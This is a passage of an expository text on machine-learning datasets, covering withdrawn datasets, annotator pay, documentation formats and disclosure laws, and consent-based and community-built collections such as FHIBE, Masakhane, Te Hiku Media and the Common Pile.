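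Peng, Mathur and Narayanan (2021), in *Mitigating Dataset Harms Requires Stewardship*, studied how often researchers still used withdrawn datasets. They read a sample of about a fifth of the papers that cited DukeMTMC, MS-Celeb-1M or datasets derived from them. In the sampled papers from 2020, the year after both withdrawals, they found 73 uses of DukeMTMC and 54 of MS-Celeb-1M, counting derivatives. If the sample is typical, the totals for that year were roughly 365 and 270.

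Most of these uses involved derivative datasets. Researchers used DukeMTMC-ReID, a set of cropped pictures for recognising the same person on different cameras, much more often than the original dataset. On GitHub, a site for sharing code, Peng and colleagues also found 21 collections of models trained on MS-Celeb-1M. The dataset's licence allowed only non-commercial research, but 18 of the 21 collections had licences that permitted commercial use. Microsoft had removed the original licence from its website along with the data, so users could no longer check the terms there.

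*An investigation of licensing of datasets for machine learning* (2023) reports a less worrying result. A GitHub search for the names of withdrawn datasets found only tools for cleaning the data and no systems that used it. But a search by name can easily miss derivatives and trained models, where Peng and colleagues found most of the continued use.

It is sometimes unclear whether people should stop using a derivative of a withdrawn dataset. CIFAR-10, a popular benchmark, takes its pictures from Tiny Images and remained available after the larger dataset was withdrawn. Its ten categories, such as ships and frogs, include none of the slurs that critics had found among the labels in Tiny Images, but its makers also collected the pictures without asking anyone. Someone would need to decide which of the original objections still apply, and Luccioni and colleagues found that nobody routinely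 does this. A dataset's makers and their institutions decide whether to withdraw it.

Some critics think withdrawing a dataset is the wrong response. *Multimodal datasets* (2021), a critique of LAION-400M, calls withdrawal the easy way out, argues that researchers need access to such data to study it, and prefers a stricter licence. MS-Celeb-1M suggests that a licence would not achieve much by itself, because people ignored its licence even before they lost access to it. Once others have copied a dataset, its makers can rarely enforce rules about what they do with it.

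Luccioni and colleagues therefore want dataset makers to publish a standard report on each dataset they withdraw, with a permanent identifier, in a central directory. Conferences could then check submitted papers against the directory, as some journals do with retracted articles. Such checks would have helped with DukeMTMC, since many of its later users were academics who needed a conference to accept their work, but they would do little about a company that never publishes.

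Benchmarks should be easier to retire than training datasets. As *Deprecating Benchmarks* (2025) points out, developers can run a replacement test on existing models straight away, but replacing training data means retraining the models.

Someone would also have to run the directory. The *State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 6, February 2022)* discusses giving this kind of work to an independent organisation and predicts that it would struggle for money and recognition, because academics get credit for record-breaking results. The low status of data work makes it harder to repair the damage that neglected data causes.

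### Whether data work still earns little credit

Researchers can now publish datasets more easily than when Scheuerman and colleagues did their study. In 2021 NeurIPS, a leading conference, opened a separate track for papers about datasets and benchmarks, so researchers no longer need to invent an algorithm to publish a dataset there. The track's first proceedings included the study by Peng and colleagues. By the conference's own figures, the track accepted about 170 papers in 2021 and about 460 in 2024.

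Critics disagree about whether separate conference tracks for datasets are a good sign. Scheuerman and colleagues recommend them as an incentive for data work, while Sambasivan and colleagues complain that AI conferences relegate datasets to tracks outside the mainstream. Both have a point, but a hiring committee that counts publications will probably care more about which conference published a paper than which track it was in.

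Companies' spending has changed even more, and some companies clearly treat data as important. In June 2025 Meta paid about $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI, a company that supplies labelled data, and hired its founder to lead Meta's AI work. That October investors put a $10 billion value on Mercor, which recruits doctors, lawyers and other professionals to write and grade training material. OpenAI also mentions work with experienced professionals in its public summary of the training data for GPT-6 Astra.

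Data can be valuable even if the people who make it have low pay and little standing. In January 2023, TIME magazine reported that workers in Kenya took home between $1.32 and $2 an hour for labelling descriptions of violence and sexual abuse for OpenAI. Their employer, the outsourcing company Sama, charged OpenAI $12.50 an hour, at least six times what the workers took home. Sama said this rate also had to cover its other costs, such as managers and equipment.

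Better-qualified workers earn more, but their jobs can be just as insecure. In September 2025, WIRED reported that more than 200 contractors who evaluated and improved Google's AI products had lost their jobs without warning during a dispute over pay and conditions. Many had a master's degree or a doctorate. Some earned $28 to $32 an hour and others $18 to $22 for similar work, depending on which company had hired them. Google said the contractors' employers were responsible for their working conditions.

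These reports cover particular projects, so they can't show what a typical annotator earns. Better figures are hard to find, partly because dataset papers seldom mention pay and companies disclose little about their data. Secrecy also makes it hard for workers to build a reputation. A lawyer who writes hundreds of confidential exercises for a model usually can't show them to a future employer the way an academic can show a published dataset.

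Even in open research, much of the work attracts little notice. For *Pixels and Weights*, Engdahl (2025) did fieldwork in computer vision laboratories and found that building a shared benchmark depended on "less-visible alignment work" to keep people cooperating on common standards. This work is hard to publish on its own.

A recent survey suggests that publication now rewards some kinds of data work much more than others. Yoo, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Driving Research Requires a Community-Driven Data Paradigm*, found 647 papers that introduced new real-world driving datasets between 2012 and 2026. The datasets came from nearly 50 countries, but a few received most of the citations, and many had few or none. They partly blame broken links, outdated instructions and incompatible formats for this disparity. They also say that researchers get credit almost entirely through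 publication, which leaves annotation and maintenance "invisible".

Citations are an imperfect measure of use, as Yoo and colleagues acknowledge, and some of the neglected datasets are small or poorly labelled. The team also wants to build a shared platform for driving data, so it has an interest in showing that the present system works badly. Still, its survey is good evidence that researchers can publish datasets. The larger problem is that they have little reason to maintain old ones. A student who makes a new driving dataset can publish a paper about it, while one who spends a year repairing the 647 existing datasets may have nothing to add to a list of publications.

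## Documenting datasets: what is disclosed and what is left out

Much of the work behind a dataset isn't visible in the finished files, so many critics have asked dataset makers to document it. This proposal has spread further than most of their other proposals. NeurIPS now requires documentation for the datasets it publishes, and California and the European Union require some documentation from companies that develop large models.

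Documentation can describe what a dataset contains, how people made it, or why they made it that way. The number of documents in C4 describes its contents, and the use of a block list is part of how it was made. One of the makers explained in an interview years later why the team had left that list unedited. Someone deciding whether to train a model on C4 may need only the contents and the process, but someone who wants to dispute the makers' choice also needs the reason for it.

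### Datasheets and later formats

Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues proposed the best-known format in *Datasheets for Datasets* (2018). They took the idea from electronics, where every component comes with a datasheet listing its operating characteristics, test results and recommended uses. Their version has more than 50 questions in seven groups, from the dataset's motivation to its maintenance. They want makers to read all the questions before collecting any data, because a question about consent, for example, is most useful while makers can still ask people for it. They also oppose generating datasheets automatically, because makers would then not think through the questions.

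Gebru and colleagues tested drafts of their datasheet questions with product teams at two large American technology companies. The teams tended to avoid legal and ethical questions when these were in a separate section, so the researchers moved those questions into the sections on each stage of the work. On lawyers' advice, they also replaced questions about legal compliance with factual ones.

Emily Bender and Batya Friedman proposed data statements in the same year for datasets of text and speech. These focus on people, such as those who wrote, spoke or annotated the language, and include a "curation rationale", the reason for selecting the texts. In 2021 Ben Hutchinson and colleagues, including Denton and Hanna, borrowed a method from software engineering and proposed separate documents for a dataset's requirements, design, implementation, testing and maintenance. Of these formats, theirs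 is the most likely to preserve the reasons for decisions, because makers set out their design choices in advance and keep a diary as they work, but it is probably also the most laborious.

Later formats are quicker to fill in. *Data Cards* (2022), a template from Google, lists collection methods to choose from, such as paid crowdsourcing or scraping. One option is "Unknown", which is useful for makers who build on older datasets. Makers are also asked to say what they collected but excluded.

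Prose documents are hard to compare, especially when they follow different formats. *TEDI* (2025), which proposes a common set of indicators for comparing them, notes that no global standard requires particular information. Croissant, a machine-readable format, partly addresses this problem with fixed fields. *CroissantMiner* (Arda, Yavuz and colleagues, 2026) counts 30 fields, of which ten cover basics such as the name and licence, and 20 cover "responsible AI" topics such as collection, annotation and limitations. With enough completed records, a researcher could search for every Korean dataset whose licence allows commercial use.

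Fixed fields work better for facts than for explanations. Arda and colleagues had volunteers check entries that an AI model had extracted from dataset papers. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the volunteers scored 0.96 on whether a dataset is continuously updated, but 0.45 on how its makers analysed the annotations. They disagreed even about who a dataset's publisher was, because it could be the website that hosts it, the conference or the makers' employer.

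### A datasheet for an invented dataset

Suppose a charity photographs bus stops in one city so that a program can tell wheelchair users what to expect at each stop. The datasheet for these photographs might answer some of Gebru and colleagues' questions, slightly shortened here, as follows.

| Question | The charity's answer | What the answer gives |
|---|---|---|
| For what purpose was the dataset created? | To train a program that recognises shelters, benches and raised kerbs | Reason |
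| How many instances are there? | 2,400 photographs of 800 stops | Contents |
| Is the sample representative of the larger set? | No. The city has 2,000 stops, and these 800 are all near railway stations because the volunteers had no car | Contents and reason |
| Over what timeframe was the data collected? | May and June 2025, in daylight | Process |
| Who was involved, and how were they compensated? | Six unpaid volunteers took the pictures, and two annotators earned £14 an hour | Process |
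| Did the individuals in question consent? | No. Some passers-by appear, with their faces blurred | Process |

A city council that hoped to use the program at all 2,000 stops would learn from the third answer that it needs more pictures. But the charity doesn't explain in the datasheet why it chose to label shelters, benches and kerbs. Gebru and colleagues ask makers to describe their labels, but not to justify them. A wheelchair user might have put the width of the pavement first, and readers can't tell whether the charity asked any wheelchair users.

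Dataset documentation often leaves out the reasoning behind the labels and the way the makers framed the collection. In *Documenting Computer Vision Datasets*, Miceli, Yang and colleagues (2021) compared six proposed or completed forms of documentation and found that only one covered both.

### How much documentation exists

*Navigating Dataset Documentations in AI* (Yang, Liang and Zou, 2024) examined all 24,065 datasets that were on Hugging Face, a popular site for sharing models and data, in March 2023. Only 30.9% had a "dataset card" (a page describing the dataset) with anything written on it, but these datasets accounted for 95.0% of downloads.

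Hugging Face recommends five sections for a dataset card. Among cards that weren't blank, 86.0% of those for the 100 most downloaded datasets had all five, compared with 7.9% of those for datasets nobody had downloaded. Even in the top 100, the section on social impact, biases and limitations made up 2.1% of the text, while the general description made up 36.2%. Length is a rough measure, since one sentence is enough to warn that a speech dataset contains mostly male speakers, but such short sections are unlikely to contain much about the makers' reasons. Hugging Face's own research found that people consider limitations the hardest part to write about.

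Yang and colleagues suggest that good documentation attracts users. They trained a model to predict a dataset's downloads from the text of its card, and it predicted 1.85% fewer downloads when they deleted the instructions for using the data. The effect is small and only predicted. Popularity may also lead to better documentation, because makers of popular datasets get more questions and have more reason to answer them in one place.

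Documentation is much thinner in some languages. Choi, Park and Song (2025), in *No Language Data Left Behind*, took the 700 most downloaded datasets for each of four languages in January 2025, then focused on the monolingual ones. All five sections appeared on 18.41% of the English cards, 7.67% of the Chinese, 2.46% of the Korean and 1.64% of the Japanese. Some makers may give the same information under other headings, but the Japanese and Korean cards were also about a quarter as long as the English ones. Reviewers who don't speak a language can't easily inspect the data, so they depend more on the documentation.

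Dataset papers are more informative than cards, at least for popular datasets. The 602 papers in Arda and colleagues' study reported an average of 19.2 of the 30 Croissant fields. More than 90% mentioned limitations, but fewer than a quarter reported when the makers had collected the data. Without that information, readers may not know which period a dataset represents. An AI model extracted the information from the papers, and people checked its output for only 102 of them, so the exact figures are uncertain.

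Conferences have very different rules for documenting datasets. Winata, Anugraha and colleagues (2025), in *Datasheets Aren't Enough*, report that NeurIPS required Croissant files and a checklist for dataset papers in 2025, and added the responsible AI fields in 2026. As of 2025, ICML and ICLR required neither datasheets nor checklists for datasets, and the leading computer vision conferences did not even promote them. Computer vision, the field that Scheuerman and colleagues criticised in 2021, had therefore changed its formal rules very little.

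Winata and colleagues also complain that datasheets describe a dataset without measuring how good it is. They say users seldom consult datasheets, though they give no figures. They want reviewers, with help from AI models, to assess each dataset on ten points, such as who the annotators were and how the makers checked quality. This would make it harder for dataset makers to give vague answers. But in a sample of 100 of the team's own expert assessments, 26 were wrong even after a second expert reviewed them. A dataset could also do well on clear instructions and careful checking even if its categories made no sense.

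### Whether documents change what users do

Documentation does little good if nobody acts on it. In July 2020, Boyd tested datasheets on 23 machine-learning engineers (*Understanding and Intervening in Machine Learning Ethics*, 2020). Each had to plan a face-recognition system for a jewellery chain that wanted to spot repeat thieves and suspicious behaviour. They all got a sample of 171 photographs, about 71% of men and 89% of white people. Eleven engineers, chosen at random, also got a datasheet, which acknowledged that the source was heavily male and white and that the people pictured had not necessarily agreed to this use.

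The engineers thought aloud as they worked, so Boyd could record whether they raised an ethical issue before anyone asked. Seven of the 11 with a datasheet did, compared with four of the 12 without one. This is weak evidence, because random assignment would produce a gap at least this large in the datasheet's favour about 15% of the time even if the datasheet had no effect. All four engineers who considered replacing the dataset had the datasheet. That would happen by chance only about 4% of the time, though it was one of several outcomes Boyd examined.

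While reading the datasheet, one engineer joked about not caring about much of it, then began to feel uncomfortable on reaching the answer that nobody had analysed the dataset's impact on the people in it. The engineer would not have learned this from a scraped dataset with no datasheet. Another engineer took the datasheet's existence as a sign that somebody had already discussed the concerns about data use. This engineer kept reading critically, but a busier one might have stopped there.

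When Boyd finally asked about ethical or legal issues, nearly everyone could name one. Some of a datasheet's benefit may therefore come from reminding engineers that ethics is part of their job, which a manager could do with one question. The experiment also took place during the protests after George Floyd's killing, when more engineers than usual were probably thinking about race and policing. Participants did not have to give up a real dataset or miss a real deadline.

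### Disclosure laws

Datasheets are usually voluntary, and companies that keep their training data secret have little reason to publish them. Lawmakers have therefore begun to require disclosure. California's AB 2013, which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires developers of generative AI to publish a "high-level summary" of their training data. According to Orr's *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide* (2026), the summary covers twelve topics, including how the company acquired and filtered the data and whether the data includes copyrighted material.

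Elon Musk's company xAI challenged the law in court. It argued that the law violates the Fifth Amendment, which protects property, by forcing the company to reveal trade secrets, and the First Amendment by compelling it to speak. A federal court in California denied the challenge in March 2026, and xAI is appealing.

The early disclosures are vague. OpenAI's disclosure lists publicly available internet sources, datasets licensed from third parties, synthetic data, human-labelled data and data from users. Readers can't tell from this whether OpenAI used a particular book or how much of the text is in Swahili. Orr uses the legal scholar Evelyn Douek's phrase "transparency theater" for statements like this, which satisfy a rule without helping anyone hold the company to account.

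The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to provide a "sufficiently detailed summary" of their training data, and the European Commission published a template for it in July 2025. Developers must name the large public datasets they used and describe their licensed, user and synthetic data. For web data, they must list the top 10% of domains by amount of content scraped, though small companies can list fewer. They must also describe how they handled copyright opt-outs and illegal content.

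A large newspaper can probably use such a list to find out whether a developer scraped its site. The summaries are least useful to people whose writing is already the least visible, such as those with small blogs, who probably can't check because their blogs are unlikely to be in the top 10%.

The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Some of the 46 models for which the AI Accountability Lab found no summary may not have to comply yet, because models released before August 2025 have until August 2027. In December 2025, just before California's law took effect, the Foundation Model Transparency Index found that companies were especially secretive about how they acquired their data and about its characteristics.

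### Why contents may not be enough

Orr, who earlier interviewed dataset makers with Kate Crawford, argues that even detailed summaries of contents would not make companies accountable. The argument goes roughly as follows:

1. To hold a company to account for a choice, people have to be able to contest it.
2. To contest it, they need to know how the company made it and why.
3. Disclosures list what is in the data but say very little about why it is there.
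4. Makers also write them afterwards, and turn a messy series of decisions into a tidy account in which nothing could have gone differently.
5. So disclosures leave people unable to contest the choices that matter.

Anthropic, Google and OpenAI run their own web crawlers, but outsiders don't know what determines which pages they collect first. A list of the collected websites would not reveal the rule used to select them.

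The second step is the weakest, because people can often object to a choice for its effects without knowing the reasons behind it. Years before the interviews revealed why C4's makers had used a block list, Dodge and colleagues showed that the list had removed a disproportionate amount of text in African American Language. They needed the data and a description of the process, but not the makers' reasons.

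Documentation is more useful for deciding what should change when it gives reasons. C4's makers used somebody else's word blocklist unchanged because they thought this was neutral, so critics have to persuade them that adopting it was a choice about values, as well as offer a better list. If the makers had used the list by mistake, a better list would have solved the problem. Without knowing the reason, critics might have spent their time correcting individual words.

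Miceli and colleagues, including Hanna, made a related argument in 2021. They drew on 30 interviews, some from Miceli's fieldwork at the annotation companies in Argentina and Bulgaria. In one project, a European client ordered pictures of faces from five groups: Caucasian, African, Middle Eastern, Latin American and Asian. The founder of the Bulgarian company found it "very debatable" that these five could classify everyone in the world, but the workers collected the pictures as instructed. A datasheet for this project would list the five groups but would probably not mention that the client had chosen them or that the workers had no say.

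Miceli and colleagues want documentation to record such relationships. They propose that clients, managers and workers write it together and question assumptions everybody takes for granted, a practice they call reflexivity. They did not test this, and it isn't obvious that it would work. The client pays for the documentation as well as the data. A company that depends on the client for its next contract is unlikely to write that the categories were a bad idea, and its workers have even more to lose.

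Documentation can also be used against workers. The Argentine company recorded who was responsible for each mistake, even when someone fixed it before the client could notice. These workers have good reason to keep their doubts out of the record. Ensuring that records can't be used against them would probably do more to make documentation honest than adding questions to a form.

### Secrecy, lawsuits and cost

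Companies have understandable reasons for disclosing little. The choice of data can be a commercial advantage, and a precise account of filtering and mixing would help competitors copy a model. Gebru and colleagues accept that even a datasheet may reveal proprietary information. However, this reason for secrecy applies much more plausibly to some facts than to others. A rival may benefit from knowing the exact proportion of code in a training mix, but probably not from knowing how much the annotators earned or whether anyone asked for consent.

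Disclosure can also invite lawsuits. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a case brought by authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. After such a settlement, a company's lawyers will prefer "publicly available internet sources" to a list of titles. The legal risk explains the vagueness but is a poor reason to allow it, because the laws are meant to inform, among others, the people who could use a full list to sue.

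Cost is a better objection, particularly for small organisations. An employee of the Argentine company told Miceli and colleagues that if a client buys 80 hours of work for a short project and the company spends 20 of them on documentation, the project is no longer profitable. An engineer at an American start-up said it would take far too long to write down everything his colleagues knew. An intern at the Bulgarian company said that a customer would have to demand more documentation for the company to produce it, and had never heard of one doing so.

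Automation could reduce the work of documenting datasets. People created more than 32,000 datasets a month on Hugging Face in 2025, far more than anyone could document carefully by hand. Arda and colleagues found that AI models can extract much of the Croissant information from a paper, but do worst on the long answers about responsible AI. Models also can't extract reasons that nobody wrote down. It makes sense to automate the recording of facts such as file sizes and languages, so that dataset makers can spend their time on the questions only they can answer.

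Supporters of the current laws can also reply that partial disclosure is better than none. Even a vague statement gives journalists and regulators something to check, and a company that publishes a false one takes a legal risk. These benefits depend on outsiders being able to check the statement. Gebru and colleagues themselves say that a datasheet is not proof of what a dataset contains. Dodge and colleagues could test claims about C4 because they could rebuild it, but nobody outside OpenAI can rebuild the company's training data.

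Regulators can request more information than the public sees. Besides the public summary, the AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation and give it to the Commission's AI Office on request. This must cover where the data came from, how the developer selected and filtered it, and the rationale for key design choices in training. European law already requires some of the reasons Orr wants, but in a confidential document. Confidentiality protects trade secrets, but the people represented in the data have to rely on officials to request the document and notice any problems in it.

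## Building datasets more slowly and for particular contexts

Users can learn from a datasheet that a dataset leaves people out, but those people are still missing, so some critics want to change how datasets are made. They would start from a stated purpose, involve the people the data describes, and accept smaller datasets as a result. Several teams have now worked this way, so we can examine what they produced and the trade-offs they made.

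### What archivists do differently

Archivists have collected records of people's lives for much longer than machine-learning researchers have. Jo and Gebru (2019), in *Lessons from Archives*, place methods of collecting on a scale from "laissez-faire" to "interventionist". A web scrape is close to the laissez-faire end because its makers take whatever is available. At the other end, archivists decide what belongs in a collection before they look for it. At the Hoover Archives in California, whose staff Jo and Gebru interviewed, the process has four stages:

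1. A mission statement names the subjects or groups that the archive will document.
2. A collection policy specifies what to collect, what to leave out and where to look.
3. In appraisal, curators judge whether a particular set of papers fits the mission, is rare and authentic, and will matter to future generations.
4. In processing, staff index the papers and discard any that are irrelevant or would invade someone's privacy.

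Committees handle the first two stages and professional curators the other two. In community archives, the group that the records describe owns the collection. The Mukurtu software, for example, lets Indigenous communities upload material, label it in their own words, flag what is sensitive and decide who may see it.

To show what this would change, Jo and Gebru rework WebText, the 8 million documents OpenAI used to train its language model GPT-2 in 2019. OpenAI collected pages linked in Reddit posts that had at least three more upvotes than downvotes. An archivist would first write a mission statement, acknowledging in it that WebText is a scrape of Reddit links for research on language models, not for commercial use. If OpenAI wanted to cover American English as a whole, the archivist would write a second mission statement for a companion dataset of language from people who seldom write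 online.

The collection policy would then list who is missing. Reddit's American users were mostly young and urban, and about twice as likely to be men as women, so the list would include older people, rural areas and immigrant neighbourhoods. Staff would look for community archives that already hold these people's words, then send out recording kits or interviewers to collect oral histories. A committee would decide what to do with sensitive or extremist material.

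A companion dataset built from interviews would bring in much of the context and care that OpenAI's method left out, but Jo and Gebru did not try to build one or estimate the work involved. An hour of speech contains roughly 9,000 words, so collecting even 1% as much text as WebText would take more than 7,000 hours of interviews. The dataset would be more useful for testing a model, or for a last stage of training, than for teaching it English from scratch.

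Archivists have also left people out. Until the 1960s, they mostly preserved the papers of governments and social elites. Jo and Gebru accept that selective collecting gives curators power, but argue that having several people work in stages spreads that power more widely than leaving it to a single engineer. That is true, though Harding's point about shared biases applies to committees too.

Their proposal to make dataset building a profession may be easier to adopt. Archivists who break their association's code of ethics can lose their membership, which gives them a reason to resist an employer who wants them to work less carefully. Dataset makers have nothing similar. A maker of WorldStrat, the satellite image collection, told Orr and Crawford that "there's no real guidelines" for the problems they all face.

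### Buying pictures with consent

The Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE) is the most thorough attempt so far to make an image dataset with consent. A team at Sony AI that included Scheuerman built it to test whether vision models treat groups of people differently. It contains 10,318 pictures of 1,981 people in 81 countries and territories (Xiang, Andrews and colleagues, 2025, *Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking*).

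Three data vendors recruited people to submit pictures of themselves. Participants signed consent forms and reported their own pronouns, ancestry and appearance, so annotators did not have to guess. The median payment was 12 times the local minimum wage. Participants can withdraw at any time and keep the money, and the team has promised to replace withdrawn pictures as far as it can. Software painted over bystanders and number plates, and people then checked every picture.

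The vendors delivered 28,703 pictures for nearly $308,500, or about $30 for each picture the team kept. Quality checks, lawyers and a data platform cost about $450,000 more. These figures don't include the time of the 25 researchers, engineers and managers who worked on the project at least part-time over two to three years. At $30 each, the pictures alone for a dataset as large as ImageNet would cost more than $400 million.

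The team rejected 6,868 pictures for poor quality or for not meeting the specifications, and 5,855 for problems with consent or copyright forms. It removed another 3,848 because the sender might not have been the person in the picture. Vendors had offered more money to groups that were hard to recruit, such as older people, and Xiang and colleagues suspect that this encouraged fraud. When they checked 400 of the remaining participants by hand, they found pictures of 14 online and removed those participants too. If the rate is the same among those they did not check, FHIBE still contains about 55 people whose pictures can be found online. Some may have posted their own photographs, but a signed form does not prove that the person pictured consented.

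Three face-verification models were less accurate for people who use "she", and the detailed labels let the team trace this to these people's more varied hairstyles. A developer could make a model less sensitive to hairstyles without collecting more women's faces. In another test, models detected people with darker skin more accurately on FHIBE, but people with lighter skin more accurately on FACET, an earlier benchmark. For one of the models, the difference on FHIBE disappeared in pictures that showed most of the body. Someone using only one of these datasets, without such labels, could have drawn the wrong conclusion about skin colour.

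FHIBE serves care and positionality better than contextuality, since it is meant to work for many tasks and countries. Its method of getting consent affected who took part. Participants had to deal with an online vendor and, to show they could understand the forms, answer at least two of three English vocabulary questions correctly. About 45% of its pictures come from Africa, compared with 3% or less in three well-known scraped datasets, but only 0.3% come from the world's poorest countries.

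People who knowingly submit a picture for a dataset also tend to stand in the middle of the frame. FHIBE scored 70 on a measure of visual variety, compared with between 86 and 151 for three scraped datasets, and 29 and 42 for two earlier datasets made with consent. Models did better on FHIBE than on scraped test sets for many tasks, so a good result on FHIBE may overstate how well a model handles candid photographs.

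### Communities that collect their own language

Sony's participants supplied data for a project that other people had designed, whereas Masakhane, a network of volunteers working on African languages, wanted speakers to take part in every stage of a project. In *Participatory Research for Low-resourced Machine Translation*, Nekoto, Marivate and colleagues (2020) argue that these languages lack researchers, curators and reviewers as well as text. In 2018, only 5 of 2,695 institutional affiliations at the leading language-technology conferences were African.

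Masakhane required no qualifications. It offered tutorials, mentors and weekly online meetings, and members worked on the languages they cared about. Within about a year, more than 400 people from at least 20 countries had joined. They published 46 translation benchmarks, with trained models, mostly for translating from English into 39 African languages.

For most of these languages, the largest available source was JW300, a collection of Jehovah's Witnesses' religious texts. The usual test would have been to translate more sentences from it. Eleven volunteers went beyond this collection by correcting 707 translations of a Covid-19 survey and TED talks in ten days, often with help from friends and family. The table compares some of the results, scored from 0 to 100 by their overlap with a reference translation.

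| Language | Training examples | Score on religious text | Score on Covid-19 survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dendi | 6,937 | 22.3 | 0.3 |
| Nigerian Pidgin | 20,214 | 23.3 | 3.0 |
| Fon | 27,510 | 31.1 | 15.4 |
| Igbo | 414,467 | 34.9 | 11.9 |
| Yoruba | 415,100 | 38.6 | 85.9 |

The survey used the volunteer's correction of the model's output as the reference, which should make a high score easier to get. Dendi's score of almost zero therefore means the volunteer rewrote nearly everything. Researchers who couldn't read Dendi would have seen only the score of 22.3.

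Igbo and Yoruba had about the same amount of training data but very different results. Nekoto and colleagues explain that Igbo has many dialects, which the training text mixed together, while the evaluator had to choose one. A dataset for a single language can therefore repeat, on a smaller scale, the mistake of treating different people as the same. However, each language had only one judge, so a lenient judge may account for part of Yoruba's high score.

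Masakhane's members therefore added context to the testing before they added it to the training text, which was still mostly religious, though some had begun to change that. A Namibian member was holding sessions with Damara speakers to record phrases about clothing, songs and prayers, and a translator at South Africa's parliament helped the group get parliamentary texts.

Te Hiku Media, a Māori radio station in the far north of New Zealand, has more control over its data. It has archived its broadcasts since 1990. To build a speech recogniser for the Māori language, it asked people to record themselves and got more than 300 hours of labelled speech in ten days, according to *Indigenous ASR* (Mahelona and Jones, 2020). Collecting data with a community's consent can evidently be fast, though the station had spent decades earning people's trust.

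*Solving Failure Modes in the Creation of Trustworthy Language Technologies* (Leoni, Steven and colleagues, 2024) reports that Te Hiku's training data has since grown from about 400 hours to 5,000. The recogniser's word error rate fell from 27% to 10%, partly because the team also changed the model's design. *Future-proofing te reo with data science* (Cleary, 2024) puts the recogniser's accuracy at 92% and cites Time magazine's report that it outperformed similar attempts by large technology companies. Te Hiku measures errors on test sentences that its own staff chose, which suits the station's purposes but makes comparisons with general-purpose systems harder to interpret.

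The station's language specialists can also reject a model that scores well. Speakers of the local dialect pronounce "wh" as "h", so "whakarongo" (listen) sounds like "hakarongo". One new model had a lower error rate than its predecessor but sometimes spelled these words as they sound, turning "whakamua" (forward) into the meaningless "haka mua". The specialists would not release a model that failed its intended users this way, though a developer who looked only at the error rate would have. The team suspected that 930 hours of added English had caused the problem, and fixed it by adding about 90 hours of varied Māori speech and over 500 hours of artificial recordings that switch between languages.

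### Collective rights over data

*Te Reo Irirangi o Te Hiku o Te Ika*, an article about the station, points out that many Indigenous communities are wary of such technology because others have exploited their knowledge without consent, payment or recognition. People who contribute recordings to Te Hiku keep ownership of them, according to The Spinoff's *Reclaiming the future*. Te Hiku's licence, named after the Māori idea of guardianship, forbids using the station's tools for discrimination or surveillance.

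Carroll, Garba and colleagues (2020), in *The CARE Principles for Indigenous Data Governance*, set out a more general approach, which Indigenous researchers and their allies first drafted at a workshop in Botswana in 2018. It has four principles:

- Collective benefit: Indigenous peoples should gain from the use of their data, for example through better public services.
- Authority to control: they should decide the rules for the data, including data that other organisations hold.
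- Responsibility: people who use the data should build respectful relationships and help communities develop their own skills.
- Ethics: Indigenous peoples themselves should judge the harms, benefits and future uses.

The CARE principles complement an older set called FAIR, under which researchers should make data findable, accessible, interoperable and reusable. CARE also goes further than individual consent. A recording of a family history describes many people, so one member's consent may not be enough.

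This raises the question of who may sign for a group. Carroll and colleagues give authority to Indigenous nations and communities, many of which have governing bodies that can negotiate and settle disputes. Speakers of African American Language have no such body, so it is unclear whom a dataset maker would ask. Community control also conflicts with open inspection, which exposed the abuse images in LAION-5B. A community that restricts its data has to find errors largely by itself, as Te Hiku did.

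### ROOTS: community curation on a large scale

BigScience, a research collaboration that the company Hugging Face coordinated in 2021 and 2022, tried to involve speakers of the included languages in making a dataset large enough to train a big language model. The resulting ROOTS corpus, described in a 2022 paper by Hugo Laurençon and colleagues, contains 1.6 terabytes of text in 46 human languages and 13 programming languages. Participants chose and documented the sources of about 62% of it. The rest came from OSCAR, a filtered version of Common Crawl, and fluent speakers helped set the filters for their languages.

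BigScience also designed a system for governing its data. Under a plan by Yacine Jernite and colleagues, the organisations and people with rights in the data would keep control of it, and hosts in different countries would store it and manage access under agreed rules. The full network would have needed long-term funding and many separate agreements, which was too much for a project of about a year, so BigScience instead released much of the corpus through Hugging Face and asked users to accept its ethical charter.

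ROOTS suited particular contexts better than a plain scrape would have, but very unevenly. English made up about 30% of it, while Tumbuka, a language of Malawi and Zambia, had about as much text as a short novel. There were so few sources in Tumbuka that choosing them carefully could not help much.

BigScience trained the model BLOOM on the corpus. BigScience reported that, in English, BLOOM performed about as well as the first version of GPT-3 but worse than newer models. This is weak evidence about the effect of careful curation, because BLOOM was also trained on dozens of other languages.

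### Openly licensed text and library books

The Common Pile provides a better comparison with scraped data. Nikhil Kandpal and colleagues released it in 2025 as 8 terabytes of mostly English text from 30 sources, including research papers, computer code, government documents and old books. All of it is in the public domain or under a licence that allows anyone to use, change and share it. The researchers trained two models with 7 billion parameters, one on 1 trillion tokens and the other on 2 trillion, and compared them with models of a similar size trained with a similar amount of computing.

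The models performed about as well as Meta's Llama 1 and Llama 2, which were trained largely on scraped pages. They did well on academic knowledge and code but worse on tests about everyday situations, such as HellaSwag, probably because openly licensed text includes many papers and manuals but few personal blogs. In a separate test, small models trained on the Common Pile outperformed those trained on other openly licensed collections, but models trained on FineWeb's scraped pages still did better on several tasks.

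Developers can therefore make a competent model without scraping text whose owners reserve their rights, though not yet one that matches the best models. Qwen3, a Chinese model of similar size, was trained on 36 trillion tokens and scored much higher.

Libraries are another source. *Institutional Books 1.0* (Cargnelutti, Brobston and colleagues, 2025) describes 983,004 public domain volumes from Harvard Library, containing 242 billion tokens in more than 250 languages. Google scanned the books in a project that began in 2006. The team checked copyright against an established library database and published what it knew about each volume, such as its date and language. Users must accept a non-commercial licence and give their contact details. The team hopes this small obstacle will help it build relationships with users.

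These books have far better provenance than most web pages, but they represent few people living today. About 60% of the collection dates from 1820 to 1920, and the team warns that it includes racist, sexist and colonial language. The collection also reflects which authors were published and which books Harvard chose to buy. The whole collection has about a twentieth as many tokens as the web pages in Dolma 3's final mix.

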